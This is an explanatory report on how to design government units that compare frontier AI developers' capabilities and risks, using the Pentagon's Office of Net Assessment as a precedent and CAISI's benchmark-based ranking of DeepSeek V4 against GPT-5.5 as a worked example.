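# Units that monitor relative AI capability and risk across developers: how to design them

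## What is a capability and risk monitoring unit, and why would anyone want one for AI?

A capability and risk monitoring unit is a standing team in a government or company that compares what different developers' AI systems can do and warns decision-makers of new dangers. It mainly watches frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models or ones close to them. The idea draws on net assessment, a method the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment long used to compare the military, technological, economic and other factors that determine the relative strength of rivals.

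Three public bodies do parts of this work for AI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI since autumn 2026) is part of the Commerce Department and evaluates models for national security risks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

### Four features, and four neighbours

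A monitoring unit is permanent, it mixes disciplines, it compares developers with one another, and it advises without commanding.

It matters that the unit is permanent because officials mostly need to hear about change, and a panel that meets once sees only a single moment. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public institutions keep a "capability intelligence" function, with governance reviews every quarter or half-year, to detect when new kinds of harm or dependence become plausible. The paper presents a framework, which Xavier says he has not tested.

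A monitoring unit needs engineers to run tests, biologists and security specialists to judge whether the results matter outside the laboratory, and someone to summarize the findings for readers with little time. To compare rival systems, it puts them through the same tasks under the same conditions. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* gives an example of how such a unit could advise government. Companies would voluntarily report test results and computing needs to a government office, which would monitor progress and suggest actions to other parts of government but could not stop anything itself. Companies may talk more freely to a body that cannot fine them, though ministers can also ignore it more easily.

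Several kinds of organisation look similar from a distance:

- A regulator, such as the EU AI Office, supervises companies under a law and can hold them to it. A monitoring unit can only tell the regulator what it has found.
- A testing laboratory examines the models it receives. UK AISI does this. A monitoring unit needs such results, but sets them beside other evidence (computing power, security, release plans) and draws a comparison.
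- An intelligence agency, such as the CIA, collects secrets from people who do not want to give them up. A monitoring unit may read the product and suggest what to look for.
- A forecasting team asks where the whole field may go. Xavier describes recent work at the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, which lays out AI futures to 2030 ranging from a plateau to acceleration, and which found too little evidence to rule any of them out. A minister can plan with that, but it will not tell her which company leads this month.

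Real organisations straddle these lines. CAISI tests models, writes standards and tracks foreign competitors with the same small staff.

### A minister asks three questions

Suppose a minister asks her unit who is ahead in AI, by how much, and what has become dangerous since last quarter.

For the first question, the unit can begin with public material by listing the models on sale, running the same tests on each and reading the developers' papers. Test scores can mislead, however. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) explains that a model may score well because its training data included the test questions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that scores increasingly depend on scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps, so a tester who builds poor scaffolding will underrate the model. With care, the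 unit can still produce a usable ranking of released models.

But the minister asked who is ahead, and a company's best model may not have been released. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). A ranking of only released products that month would have covered a different set of systems from those CAISI had tested.

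The same gap makes the second answer unreliable. Capability lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. Suppose developer A finishes a model in September and releases it in March, while developer B finishes an equally capable model the following May and releases it in June. B is three months behind by release date but eight months behind by completion date. The minister needs the eight-month figure to know how much warning A's progress gives her about B's, but no public source contains it.

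"What has become dangerous?" is harder still to answer. The unit needs an earlier measurement, taken the same way, for comparison. It also needs to get past the safeguards. When a model refuses to help someone with a pathogen, that person learns something about the safeguard but almost nothing about whether the model could have helped. NIST reports that, for this reason, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

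| Matter | What an outsider can find | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | Prices, test scores, hands-on trials | Training methods, computing power used, contents of the training data |
| Unreleased models | Announcements and rumours | What exists, what it can do, when it will ship |
| Internal deployment (the company's own use of a model) | Whatever the company publishes | How much research the model does, and under whose supervision |
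| Safeguards | Whether the public version refuses | What the model does once the safeguards are off |
| Security | Published policies, disclosed breaches | Near misses, and how easily a thief could copy the model |

Security belongs in an assessment of which developer leads because a theft could give one developer another's capability overnight, changing the ranking without anyone training a new model.

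Internal deployment also deserves attention because a company can use a model for research long before selling it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, singles out the automation of AI research as something officials should track closely.

### The case for watching continuously

The case for permanent AI monitoring predates most of the systems it would now cover. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) began with several surprises: facial recognition spread through private firms, video forgery became easy, and biased systems reached the market. Governments lacked the information and tools to respond in time. Clark worked at Anthropic, which is now one of the companies that would be monitored.

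They argue that governments already use measurements to guide policy in other areas, such as inflation figures for the economy and traffic counts for roads, and that AI research constantly produces data too, including benchmark results, papers and estimates of computing power. In their account, the technologies that surprised officials had been in research for over a decade, so someone tracking the data could have seen them coming. Governments instead convened experts after a problem had surfaced. This is slow, and without continuous monitoring officials often couldn't have known which experts to convene, or about what.

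The later literature has kept a distinction between measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring, which is measuring repeatedly so that changes can be seen. Repeated measurement also lets an analyst compare trends. For instance, if offensive uses of AI in computer security were developing much faster than defensive ones, a government might put money into defence, which no single test would have prompted it to do.

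Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do the core monitoring work themselves and contract out some of the technical work. In-house staff would answer the questions policymakers have, build skills that other departments could use, and keep the data and tools under public control. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later argued that a government that relies on outside providers sees what developers and commercial interests choose to show. Its example was the technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, in which OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training computing power and data, citing competition and safety.

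Whittlestone and Clark predicted three consequences if governments did nothing. Companies would exploit the lack of oversight. Industry's knowledge would move further ahead of government's, until AI deployments surprised policymakers and they made laws in a hurry. And private funders would pay for monitoring that suited private interests.

Something like this surprise happened in 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models with a much greater ability to carry out large cyberattacks on their own. According to the think tank IFP, the White House hastily assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, by IFP's account, the agency that defends American critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. IFP told this story while arguing for its proposed remedy, more funding for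 CAISI.

The episode supports the case less neatly than it first appears to, because CAISI already existed and, by IFP's own account, there had been more than a year of warning that such capabilities were close. Preparation seems to have failed at least as much as foresight. Whittlestone and Clark had foreseen this problem. They thought their proposal would most naturally fail by producing a "measurement body" that never quite connects to the right parts of government, so they suggested starting with small pilots, each tied to a decision that a named official has to make. That seems right, and it implies that a unit with excellent data isn't worth funding unless an official is waiting to use it.

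It is also easier to create an office than to develop the ability to measure. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a Beijing-based international body, uses public information to rate 24 countries on their readiness for frontier AI risks. Most did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, which are among the most basic information a monitoring unit could use.

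### What Washington asked of CAISI

The most explicit official tasking of this kind is in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July of that year. Several of its recommendations amount to monitoring:

- CAISI should evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that understand cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons.
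- It should assess the security risks of using adversaries' AI in the American economy, including hidden backdoors. This work should cover the capabilities of US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
- With the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and White House offices, it should help to gather and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier projects.
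- It should build national security evaluations with partner agencies and keep them up to date.

The White House gives a reason for monitoring risk and relative capability together. America leads in AI, so its adversaries will probably soon have models as dangerous as today's American ones. On that reasoning, the capability lag is the time defenders have to prepare. If an American model can help plan a serious cyberattack today and the nearest foreign follower is eight months behind, defenders have about eight months, or less if somebody steals the model. This connection is the best argument for giving one team both jobs.

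The White House did not quite do so. It uses the phrase "AI net assessments" for something else, a regular comparison of how far the national security establishments of America, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI tools, and it gives that work to the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, lists fifteen tasks that the Plan gives CAISI, including a hackathon and standards for secure data centres, but none is to compare American developers with one another. Measured against the definition above, CAISI has a mandate to compare countries and to test individual companies' models, but no clear mandate to rank the companies.

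The Plan also doesn't bind anyone. IFP points out that it is a "should" and not a "shall". Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on evaluations but wrote that the Plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. CAISI did act on it, and by May 2026 had new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* puts the total at five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

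### Do public trackers already do this job?

People outside government already track AI and publish quickly, so it is fair to ask what a government unit would add. Epoch AI, a research group, analyses trends in machine learning and in the computing power behind it. Stanford University publishes an annual AI Index. Investment analysts follow the companies' revenue and chip purchases closely because their clients' money depends on it.

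Some of the best arguments against needing a government unit come from its advocates. America First Policy Institute argues that a small office like Epoch AI could have foreseen the AI industry's current energy shortage, because "straight lines on graphs could have told us the future". But if public graphs were enough, the government only needed to read them. IFP concedes that industry already excels at general capability tests, and proposes few CAISI staff for them. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to analyse what any customer could buy, and said they were not proposing privileged access to companies' intellectual property, though they allowed that firms might privately share information about security threats.

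The sceptic is mostly right about released models, and a new unit that spent its first year rebuilding a public leaderboard would be wasting that year. Whittlestone and Clark partly answer the sceptic by arguing that projects at think tanks and companies can be short-lived and lack a government's access to national data. That is a reason to give good trackers secure funding, but it hardly requires a new unit.

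The reply that works is based on the right-hand column of the table. Trackers cannot test models they do not know exist, or remove the safeguards from known models. *The Closing Window* warns that without visibility into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew of it. Developers have a commercial reason to keep such information from rivals, and therefore from anyone who would publish it. They are more willing to share it with a government body that can keep it confidential, as CAISI's agreements show.

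Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, observes that people inside AI companies are still learning what their systems can do, so even a unit with full access would share their uncertainty. It would also be working with tests that often miss important capabilities. Still, the sceptic's point and the reply together suggest that the unit should rely on public trackers for what they already do well and use its limited staff to study what only companies can reveal. Most of the case for a separate unit therefore depends on companies revealing something.

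### What a founder must decide

Setting up such a unit involves seven choices that constrain one another. For example, promising secrecy may give the unit more access, but it limits what the unit can publish.

- **Mandate.** The unit may compare countries, companies or both, and may study danger alone or commercial strength as well. The purpose affects the work: the Ada Lovelace Institute hoped that knowledge of other countries' progress would prevent needless racing, while the White House wants it in order to win the race.
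- **Place.** Whittlestone and Clark's options run from extra money for an existing team to a whole new department. A company could also host a unit of its own.
- **Reporting line.** Some office will direct the unit, receive its findings and have the power to change its leadership or budget. That office may not enjoy what it hears.
- **Access.** The unit can live on public information, rely on voluntary reports as GovAI proposes, or have the law behind it. *The Closing Window* favours mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with protection for whistleblowers.
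- **Secrecy.** Information that the state classifies and trade secrets that a company lends come under different rules, and an analyst who wants to compare developers needs both on one desk.
- **Staff.** The founder has to choose between people who can build tests, people who can interpret them and people whom ministers will listen to, knowing that AI companies want many of the same recruits.
- **Product.** America First Policy Institute proposes a quarterly report with a classified annex for senior security officials and congressional leaders. A quarterly report suits slow trends. For a danger that appears in the second week of the quarter, the unit also needs an alert, a formal notice addressed to somebody who can act on it.

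## What does the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment teach about designing one?

The US Defense Department made most of these choices when it set up the Office of Net Assessment in 1973 to study military rivals. An official review, the Fitzhugh panel, had complained that nobody in the Pentagon put the whole strategic picture together. According to the Department of Defense's *Net Assessment Transition Book* (2001), the office's briefing for a new administration, the panel wanted someone close to the Secretary of Defense who could tell him, without bias, how American forces compared with those of possible enemies. The armed services made their own comparisons, but tended to do so to justify programmes they had already chosen. A minister who asked AI companies to rank their own models would face the same problem.

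### The charter and its gaps

From December 2009 the office worked under a four-page order, the Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment* (2009). The order's definition of net assessment includes political factors, but only as they affect the relative military capability of nations. The purpose is to find "problems and opportunities" that deserve senior officials' attention. The word "opportunities" is worth including in a charter because an analyst who looks only for threats will tend to find the rival strong everywhere. The office's best-documented work, on the Soviet economy, was about a rival's weakness.

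The director is a Principal Staff Assistant, one of the Secretary's senior advisers, and reports directly to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary. The director therefore doesn't have to send an unwelcome finding through an under secretary whose programme it might damage.

He may also "obtain reports and information" from across the department as his work requires, within its ordinary rules on collecting them, and may write directly to the heads of its various parts. Requests to the Army, Navy and Air Force go through their civilian secretaries, and requests to field commanders normally go through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other officials "shall coordinate" with him. This authority is strong, but it works because everyone it covers has the same boss, so it would not extend to a private company or the CIA.

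The director has a looser role with the intelligence agencies. The charter gives him no means of collecting intelligence himself. He is the main contact in the Secretary's office for joint assessments with the agencies, and he represents the Secretary when the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, prepares an assessment for the whole government.

He also has to support a library of historical intelligence and "friendly force data", meaning records about America's own forces. This clause matters because if nobody kept last decade's figures at the time, it is usually too late to collect them now.

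Under another clause, the director provides objective analyses "as requested or determined necessary", so he can begin a study that nobody asked for. How freely he could do this depended on the Secretary, who set the office's topics, according to the 2001 briefing.

The charter omits several things that mattered later. It doesn't require the office to publish anything, and it requires net assessments without setting how many or how often. It doesn't oblige the Secretary to read them, give the director a fixed term, or guarantee the office funding. The office also had no statute of its own. The charter rests on the Secretary's general legal power to run his department, so any later Secretary could undo the arrangement with a signature.

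### A dozen staff and very few readers

Andrew Marshall became the office's first director in 1973 and stayed until January 2015. He was an economist who had spent more than two decades at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the military.

In 2001 the director of the Office of Net Assessment had fifteen employees, some of them serving officers, and a budget of about $8.6 million. The vast majority of that money paid contractors for studies, and one employee's job was to handle the contracts. By 2025 the office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank.

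Contractors let a small office cover unusual subjects. The 2001 agenda included Russian demography and the opinions of Russian elites. It also included histories of how Germany developed mechanised warfare and the US Navy developed carrier aviation, as precedents for the "revolution in military affairs" that the office was then studying.

The office classified almost all its assessments, so few people saw them. A 1999 study of what Asia might look like in 2025 was a rare exception. Eliot Cohen, a political scientist quoted in The New York Times (2025), recalled that some products became well known while others went to "only one or two consumers".

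One advantage of writing for the Secretary alone is that an analyst can call an American programme a failure without the criticism appearing in the press. But the office's reputation then depends on what one reader remembers and is willing to repeat.

### How a net assessment works

Bracken (2006) calls net assessment a practice, like managing a business, made up of skills that people can improve. It has no formula. Bracken, a Yale professor, had worked with net assessment practitioners for years when he wrote *Net Assessment*, a guide for military officers.

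A net assessment sets a rival's actions against one's own, as net profit sets revenue against costs. Bracken gives an example from the 1950s of what happens without one. RAND analysts were estimating the Soviet nuclear threat, but Soviet bombers had such unreliable engines that few could have crossed the Arctic to reach the United States. A handful of people in intelligence knew this, and security rules stopped them from saying so. RAND's studies therefore made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was, and the Pentagon officials who read them had no reason to suspect anything was missing.

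Bracken describes six perspectives. One is to ask how the rival, acting through a sprawling bureaucracy, will react to each move. Another is to look across long periods. For example, China added few missiles facing Taiwan in any single year, but went from almost none to more than 800 in twenty years.

A third approach is to look for important questions that nobody has studied, because even a little work on them can add a lot. In the 1970s the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn told a Pentagon audience that his institute had the world's experts on ending a nuclear war. When an official objected, Kahn replied that he had put two junior people on the question for a couple of days, and that this was more than the whole Defense Department had done.

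The analyst also studies the rival's internal politics. Politically powerful Soviet design bureaus got more than their share of the money, and Western analysts misread Soviet strategy when they assumed the resulting weapons reflected a carefully optimised plan. The analyst looks for differences in kind between competitors. In the 1970s, General Motors watched Ford and Chrysler, which made cars the way it did, and missed Toyota, which made them differently. She treats strategy as a matter of people, organisation and technology together, and head-to-head rivalry as only one of the forces that shape it.

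Practitioners mostly use scenarios, war games, trend lines and considered judgement. They distrust large computer models, which in Bracken's view give little indication of how uncertain the relationships between their variables are. He cites as a good example a two-hour British calculation of fighter losses from 1940, which led the British government not to reinforce its army in France. Marshall's office did not avoid complex models entirely. In 2001 its director chaired the steering group for a complex Pentagon war-gaming simulation, and the office coordinated the funding for its development.

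A net assessment usually does not include advice. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, describes the method as diagnostic, and Bracken leaves the choice of strategy to the policymaker. Leaving out advice probably helped the office outlast so many administrations.

### The Soviet military burden, with numbers

American strategy for a long competition with the Soviet Union depended on what share of the Soviet economy went to the military. A country can spend 6% of its output on arms for decades, but one that spends 25% with a stagnant economy will soon have to choose between weapons, investment and its people's standard of living.

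The burden is a simple fraction:

burden = military spending ÷ national output

According to a declassified CIA text, the Soviet Union spent about 14% of its economy on defense when the United States spent 7%. A net assessment needs both figures, because only together do they show that the Soviet Union was spending twice the share of a smaller economy to compete.

Outsiders could not observe either part of the fraction, military spending or total output. The Soviet state set weapons prices by decree and paid its conscripts little, and some nominally civilian organisations did military work. Output figures were also unreliable, because managers had targets to meet. Long (2018), in *Rubles, Dollars, and Power*, retells an example from an article by Marshall and a former Pentagon colleague, Abram Shulsky, in which glassmakers with targets in square metres met them by making the glass thinner.

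Suppose an analyst starts from 12%, in the middle of the range that the CIA adopted in 1976. She has 12 units of spending out of an output of 100. If either number is wrong, the true burden is

12% × (true spending ÷ estimated spending) ÷ (true output ÷ estimated output)

| | Output is 100, as estimated | Output is really 67 | Output is really 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending is 12, as estimated | 12% | 18% | 24% |
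| Spending is really 18 | 18% | 27% | 36% |

If she has missed a third of the spending, the burden rises from 12% to 18%. It rises by the same amount if she has credited the country with half as much output again as it really has. The errors multiply, so making both gives 27%. (This assumes that correcting one number leaves the other alone, which isn't quite true, because military production is part of output.)

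Both kinds of error were realistic. In 1976, after obtaining new information, the CIA raised its estimate of the Soviet military burden from 6–8% to 11–13%, as would happen if spending were about 1.7 times the earlier figure. The output estimates were challenged in the 1980s, when two Soviet economists, Khanin and Seliunin, published much lower figures for Soviet growth. Reason's *Revenge of the Skeptics* quotes Ericson, a Western analyst of their work, who estimated that if they were right, Soviet output was half to two-thirds of what the CIA believed and the burden was 25–30%.

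The arithmetic gives roughly that result. In 1989 the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the burden at 15–17%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*. Dividing those figures by one-half and two-thirds gives a range of 23% to 34%. The same year, the Soviet defence minister was still claiming 3%, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, admitted to 9%.

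Even with perfect data, analysts would have had to choose which prices to use when measuring the Soviet defense burden. CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* lists several ways analysts had expressed it, including as 8% of output in rouble prices and 11% in dollar prices.

Marshall argued while in government that the CIA's estimates were too low. He doubted that outsiders could count everything, and his article with Shulsky cites a 1950s RAND team that could assign only about half of the US Air Force's budget to particular missions, even with the official budget in hand. He also wanted a wider definition of the burden, and his office paid Charles Wolf, a RAND economist, to estimate the "cost of empire", which included Soviet aid to the rest of the Soviet bloc. Some CIA analysts disputed the size of Wolf's figures, but the agency eventually counted such costs, and by 1986 it put the burden of the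 late 1970s and early 1980s at 16–18%.

The CIA needed numbers it could defend. An analyst who lowered Soviet statistics by guesswork would have risked being accused of relying on anecdotal evidence. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis in the early 1980s, later wrote that he had "believed instinctively" in a burden of perhaps 25–40% while the agency was reporting 14–16%. He had no rigorous way to prove the higher figure.

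Analysts also disagreed about the trend. Business Week reported that the CIA saw a flat or falling burden between 1970 and 1975, within its 11–13% range, while some outside experts saw a steady rise, from 8–9% in 1960 to 14–15% in 1975. Their estimates of the level were only a few points apart, but a rising burden would have meant that the Soviet Union was giving arms increasing priority during détente, when the superpowers were supposedly relaxing their rivalry.

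Later evidence tends to support Marshall. Irina Bystrova, a Russian historian, concluded that the military-industrial complex took about 25% of Soviet output in the 1980s, although scholars still disputed the figure after the Soviet Union collapsed. Long, whose first job in the field was on a project sponsored by Marshall's office, thinks Marshall was right about the CIA's estimates up to the mid-1970s but gave the agency too little credit for improving them afterwards. Long also thinks Marshall's lobbying and outside research helped improve them.

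By the 1980s the exact figure mattered less. In a paper that went to President Reagan in October 1981, the CIA already warned that Soviet leaders could not simultaneously meet their investment needs, keep arms spending growing as before and raise living standards appreciably. That conclusion holds whether the figure was 16% or 25%. The office contributed a second opinion, and it had enough money to pay for research that the main estimator had not done.

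### Was it worth the money?

The Soviet case is unusually good evidence because the CIA's papers are now public and show the estimate changing. For most of the office's work, there is little evidence except testimony. Andrew Krepinevich, a former staff member who wrote the CNAS defence, credits the office with anticipating the return of great-power competition and China's military challenge decades early, and calls its budget "budget dust" by Pentagon standards. Bracken likewise says net assessment was the first framework to identify Asia as an area of strategic competition, in the 1980s.

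These impressive claims come from the office's friends and cover only its successes. The office produced a great many studies and kept most of them secret, so outsiders cannot count the warnings that proved wrong. Even an early, correct warning may not change what the Pentagon does.

Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, spent years asking what the office's money bought. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Grassley (2025) complained about two papers in particular. One traced American belligerence to Scotch-Irish culture, and the other examined Vladimir Putin's neurological development and whether he might have Asperger's syndrome. In January 2020, Grassley had asked for a list of five years of contracts, with their titles and costs. The office sent the list but classified all of it, and in July refused to declassify it. He had also been looking into the office's payments to Stefan Halper,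 a professor. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, reported in *Trump Shuts Down Pentagon Office Linked to Russiagate Probe* that these payments came to more than $1 million between 2012 and 2017, and connected them with the FBI's investigation of the 2016 Trump campaign.

Defenders can fairly explain the odd papers. The New York Times notes that the office took on risky research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to attempt, and that some of it therefore produced nothing tangible. If every study had looked sensible, the office would probably have been avoiding risky research. The secrecy of the contract list is much harder to defend. Some titles may have needed protection, but it is hard to believe that every title and price did.

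Grassley also charged that, as of June 2020, the office had not completed a net assessment since 2007. He proposed a law requiring one every year, on a budget of $10 million. The argument was impossible to settle because the office's charter required no product. The office could point to its many studies, and Grassley could reply that none of them was a net assessment.

The office also depended heavily on whoever was Secretary. At different times Marshall reported to the Secretary directly or through the under secretary for policy, and a 1999 reform put the office under the National Defense University for administrative purposes. In 2011 Secretary Robert Gates proposed cutting its research budget. A later Secretary, Chuck Hagel, reportedly planned to cut its funding severely and move it lower in the hierarchy. The Heritage Foundation's *Obama defunding the Pentagon's net assessment brains*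 said this would jeopardise Marshall's access to senior policymakers.

Some members of Congress defended the office. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Propose Bill to Prevent Pentagon from Moving Office of Net Assessment* quotes Mac Thornberry, a Republican congressman, who wanted it to stay "where it has been for 40 years", reporting directly to the Secretary, though by the office's own account it had moved several times during that period. The office survived Hagel's tenure, but in 2015 a new Secretary, Ash Carter, told Marshall's successor, Jim Baker, to work more on current issues, according to a news article quoted in *Memo*, a public records request by Johnston (2023).

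### Closed in March, back in October

On 13 March 2025, about five weeks after Grassley's letter, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's "disestablishment". His memo, which Breaking Defense obtained (*Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025), reassigned all the staff and cancelled the related contracts. A Pentagon spokesman said the department would draw up a plan to rebuild the office in line with its strategic priorities. In a statement carried by Fox News (2025), Grassley welcomed the decision and put the saving at over $20 million a year. RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025) warned that the Pentagon would turn to short-term priorities and be more likely to miscalculate towards China.

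Hegseth brought the office back in October 2025 with a smaller budget and a lower rank, which The Washington Post called a downgrade in its headline. The Pentagon's lists of key officials show the loss of rank. The edition from the week before the closure has Net Assessment among the Principal Staff Assistants (Department of Defense, 2025), while the August 2026 edition has it under "Former and Disestablished Positions" (Department of Defense, 2026). Under the 2009 charter, a direct line to the Secretary came with the rank, so the restored office has probably lost that direct line too.

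A statute would have made the office harder to close, but would not have guaranteed it staff or funding. Hegseth also cut the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, which Congress created, from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

### What an AI unit can copy

People who think about technology races have already taken an interest in net assessment. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions*, proposes using some of net assessment's tools for highly uncertain competitions with potentially existential stakes.

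The office's habit of combining separate pieces of information carries over best to AI, where the equivalent of the bomber engines might be a theft. Suppose a counter-intelligence officer knows that a foreign rival has copied a company's best model, while an analyst in another department is ranking the two developers by test scores. Her ranking will be wrong, and she won't be able to tell from the scores.

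The library is also worth copying, and an AI unit may need one more than the Pentagon did, because developers withdraw old models from service. A unit that hasn't kept its results, test software and settings may be unable to run an old model and a new one under the same conditions two years later.

Marshall's attention to differences in kind is also useful. For example, a single ranking would not show whether a developer sells everything it builds or keeps its best model for its own research.

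Much of the rest doesn't transfer. Marshall's office compared states, and it could get data on its own side because the charter let the director ask the Air Force what its bombers could do and expect an answer. A government unit that compares AI developers has no side of its own in that sense. Every company, including the domestic ones, is an outsider that owns its own data. A company that dislikes its ranking can also stop its voluntary data sharing, a risk Marshall's office didn't face with the Soviet Union, which never cooperated with the Pentagon.

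A unit that monitors AI developers also has to work faster than the office did. According to the 2001 briefing, most of the office's work did not demand near-term decisions. But if the nearest follower is eight months behind the leader, an analyst who waits for even a two-year trend, let alone a twenty-year one, will deliver her findings after the follower has caught up.

An AI monitoring unit would also need more than one or two readers. The Secretary of Defense could act on much of what Marshall told him. But when a model makes cyberattacks easier, the people who have to act include banks and the agencies that protect power and water supplies, and they can't use a memo that only a minister sees.

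Two of the charter's omissions, both of which drew complaints from Grassley, would be easy to fix in an AI unit. Its founders could require a comparative assessment by a fixed date each year, though the assessment itself could stay secret. They could also publish the unit's contractors and what it pays them, except for the few entries that need protection.

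## How can a unit measure which developer is ahead, and by how much?

A yearly assessment of AI developers has to turn many test results into an answer that a minister can use. In December 2025, CAISI published its tests of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on one mathematics contest (93.1% to 91.8%) but scored far lower on a set of hacking exercises (40% to 73.5%). CAISI concluded that Kimi was the best Chinese model yet and that it trailed the leading American models, but did not estimate by how much.

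CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and reported in May 2026 that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek V4 is open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run it. CAISI's method is a good public example of what a monitoring unit would do, and any unit would share most of the method's weaknesses.

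### Nine tests in five domains

CAISI used nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The strongest model in its comparison was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Domain | Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real faults in public code | 81% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
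| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level questions | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level multiple choice | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Advanced school problems | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Advanced school problems | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Advanced school problems | 99% | 96% |

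Models usually solve more problems when they have longer to work on each one, so CAISI gave every model the same limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The limit was 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and the hacking puzzles, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. The weighting counts each token a model writes in full and each token it reads as a small fraction of one. CAISI also gave every model the same scaffolding.

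CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on cloud servers it controlled, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check its setup, CAISI reran the GPQA-Diamond benchmark and got the same result that DeepSeek had published.

Two of the nine tests are not public: PortBench, which CAISI built, and the ARC-AGI-2 set, which a few outside parties may have seen. A developer can't train a model on questions it has never had. In software, DeepSeek V4 trailed by 7 points on the public test and by 34 on the private one, as one would expect if public questions had leaked into its training. But leaks can't explain everything, since the hacking puzzles are public and had the widest gap. The 32% for those puzzles is also the least certain number in the table, because CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of them and estimated the rest.

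### Putting the models on one scale

To combine the results, CAISI adapted item response theory, which examiners developed for testing people. When two students take different exams and one exam is harder, their raw marks are a poor guide to who is better, so the examiner estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats the models as the students and the tasks as the questions.

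Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

P = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. The chance approaches 1 when ability is much higher than difficulty and 0 when it is much lower. CAISI can't observe ability or difficulty directly, so it estimates both by finding the values that best fit its record of which models solved which tasks. A task that nearly every model fails gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability.

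It is easier to see what the formula implies by using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = P ÷ (1 − P) = e^(θ − δ)

When models A and B attempt the same task,

odds of A ÷ odds of B = e^(θA − θB)

If the formula holds, task difficulty cancels out and A's advantage over B is the same multiple on every task. CAISI can then compare models that took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. It needs to do this because the chart in its May evaluation covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks, several of them older than DeepSeek V4.

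CAISI reports ability in points, as chess federations do, and 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so the gap is 460 points:

3^(460 ÷ 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 12.5 times DeepSeek's. (The tripling is rounded. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) defines the scale as ten times the odds for every 400 points, which gives about 14.) If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it in 12.5 ÷ 13.5 of its attempts, or about 93%. If DeepSeek solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58% of the time. If DeepSeek solves it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time, and a user might never notice the difference.

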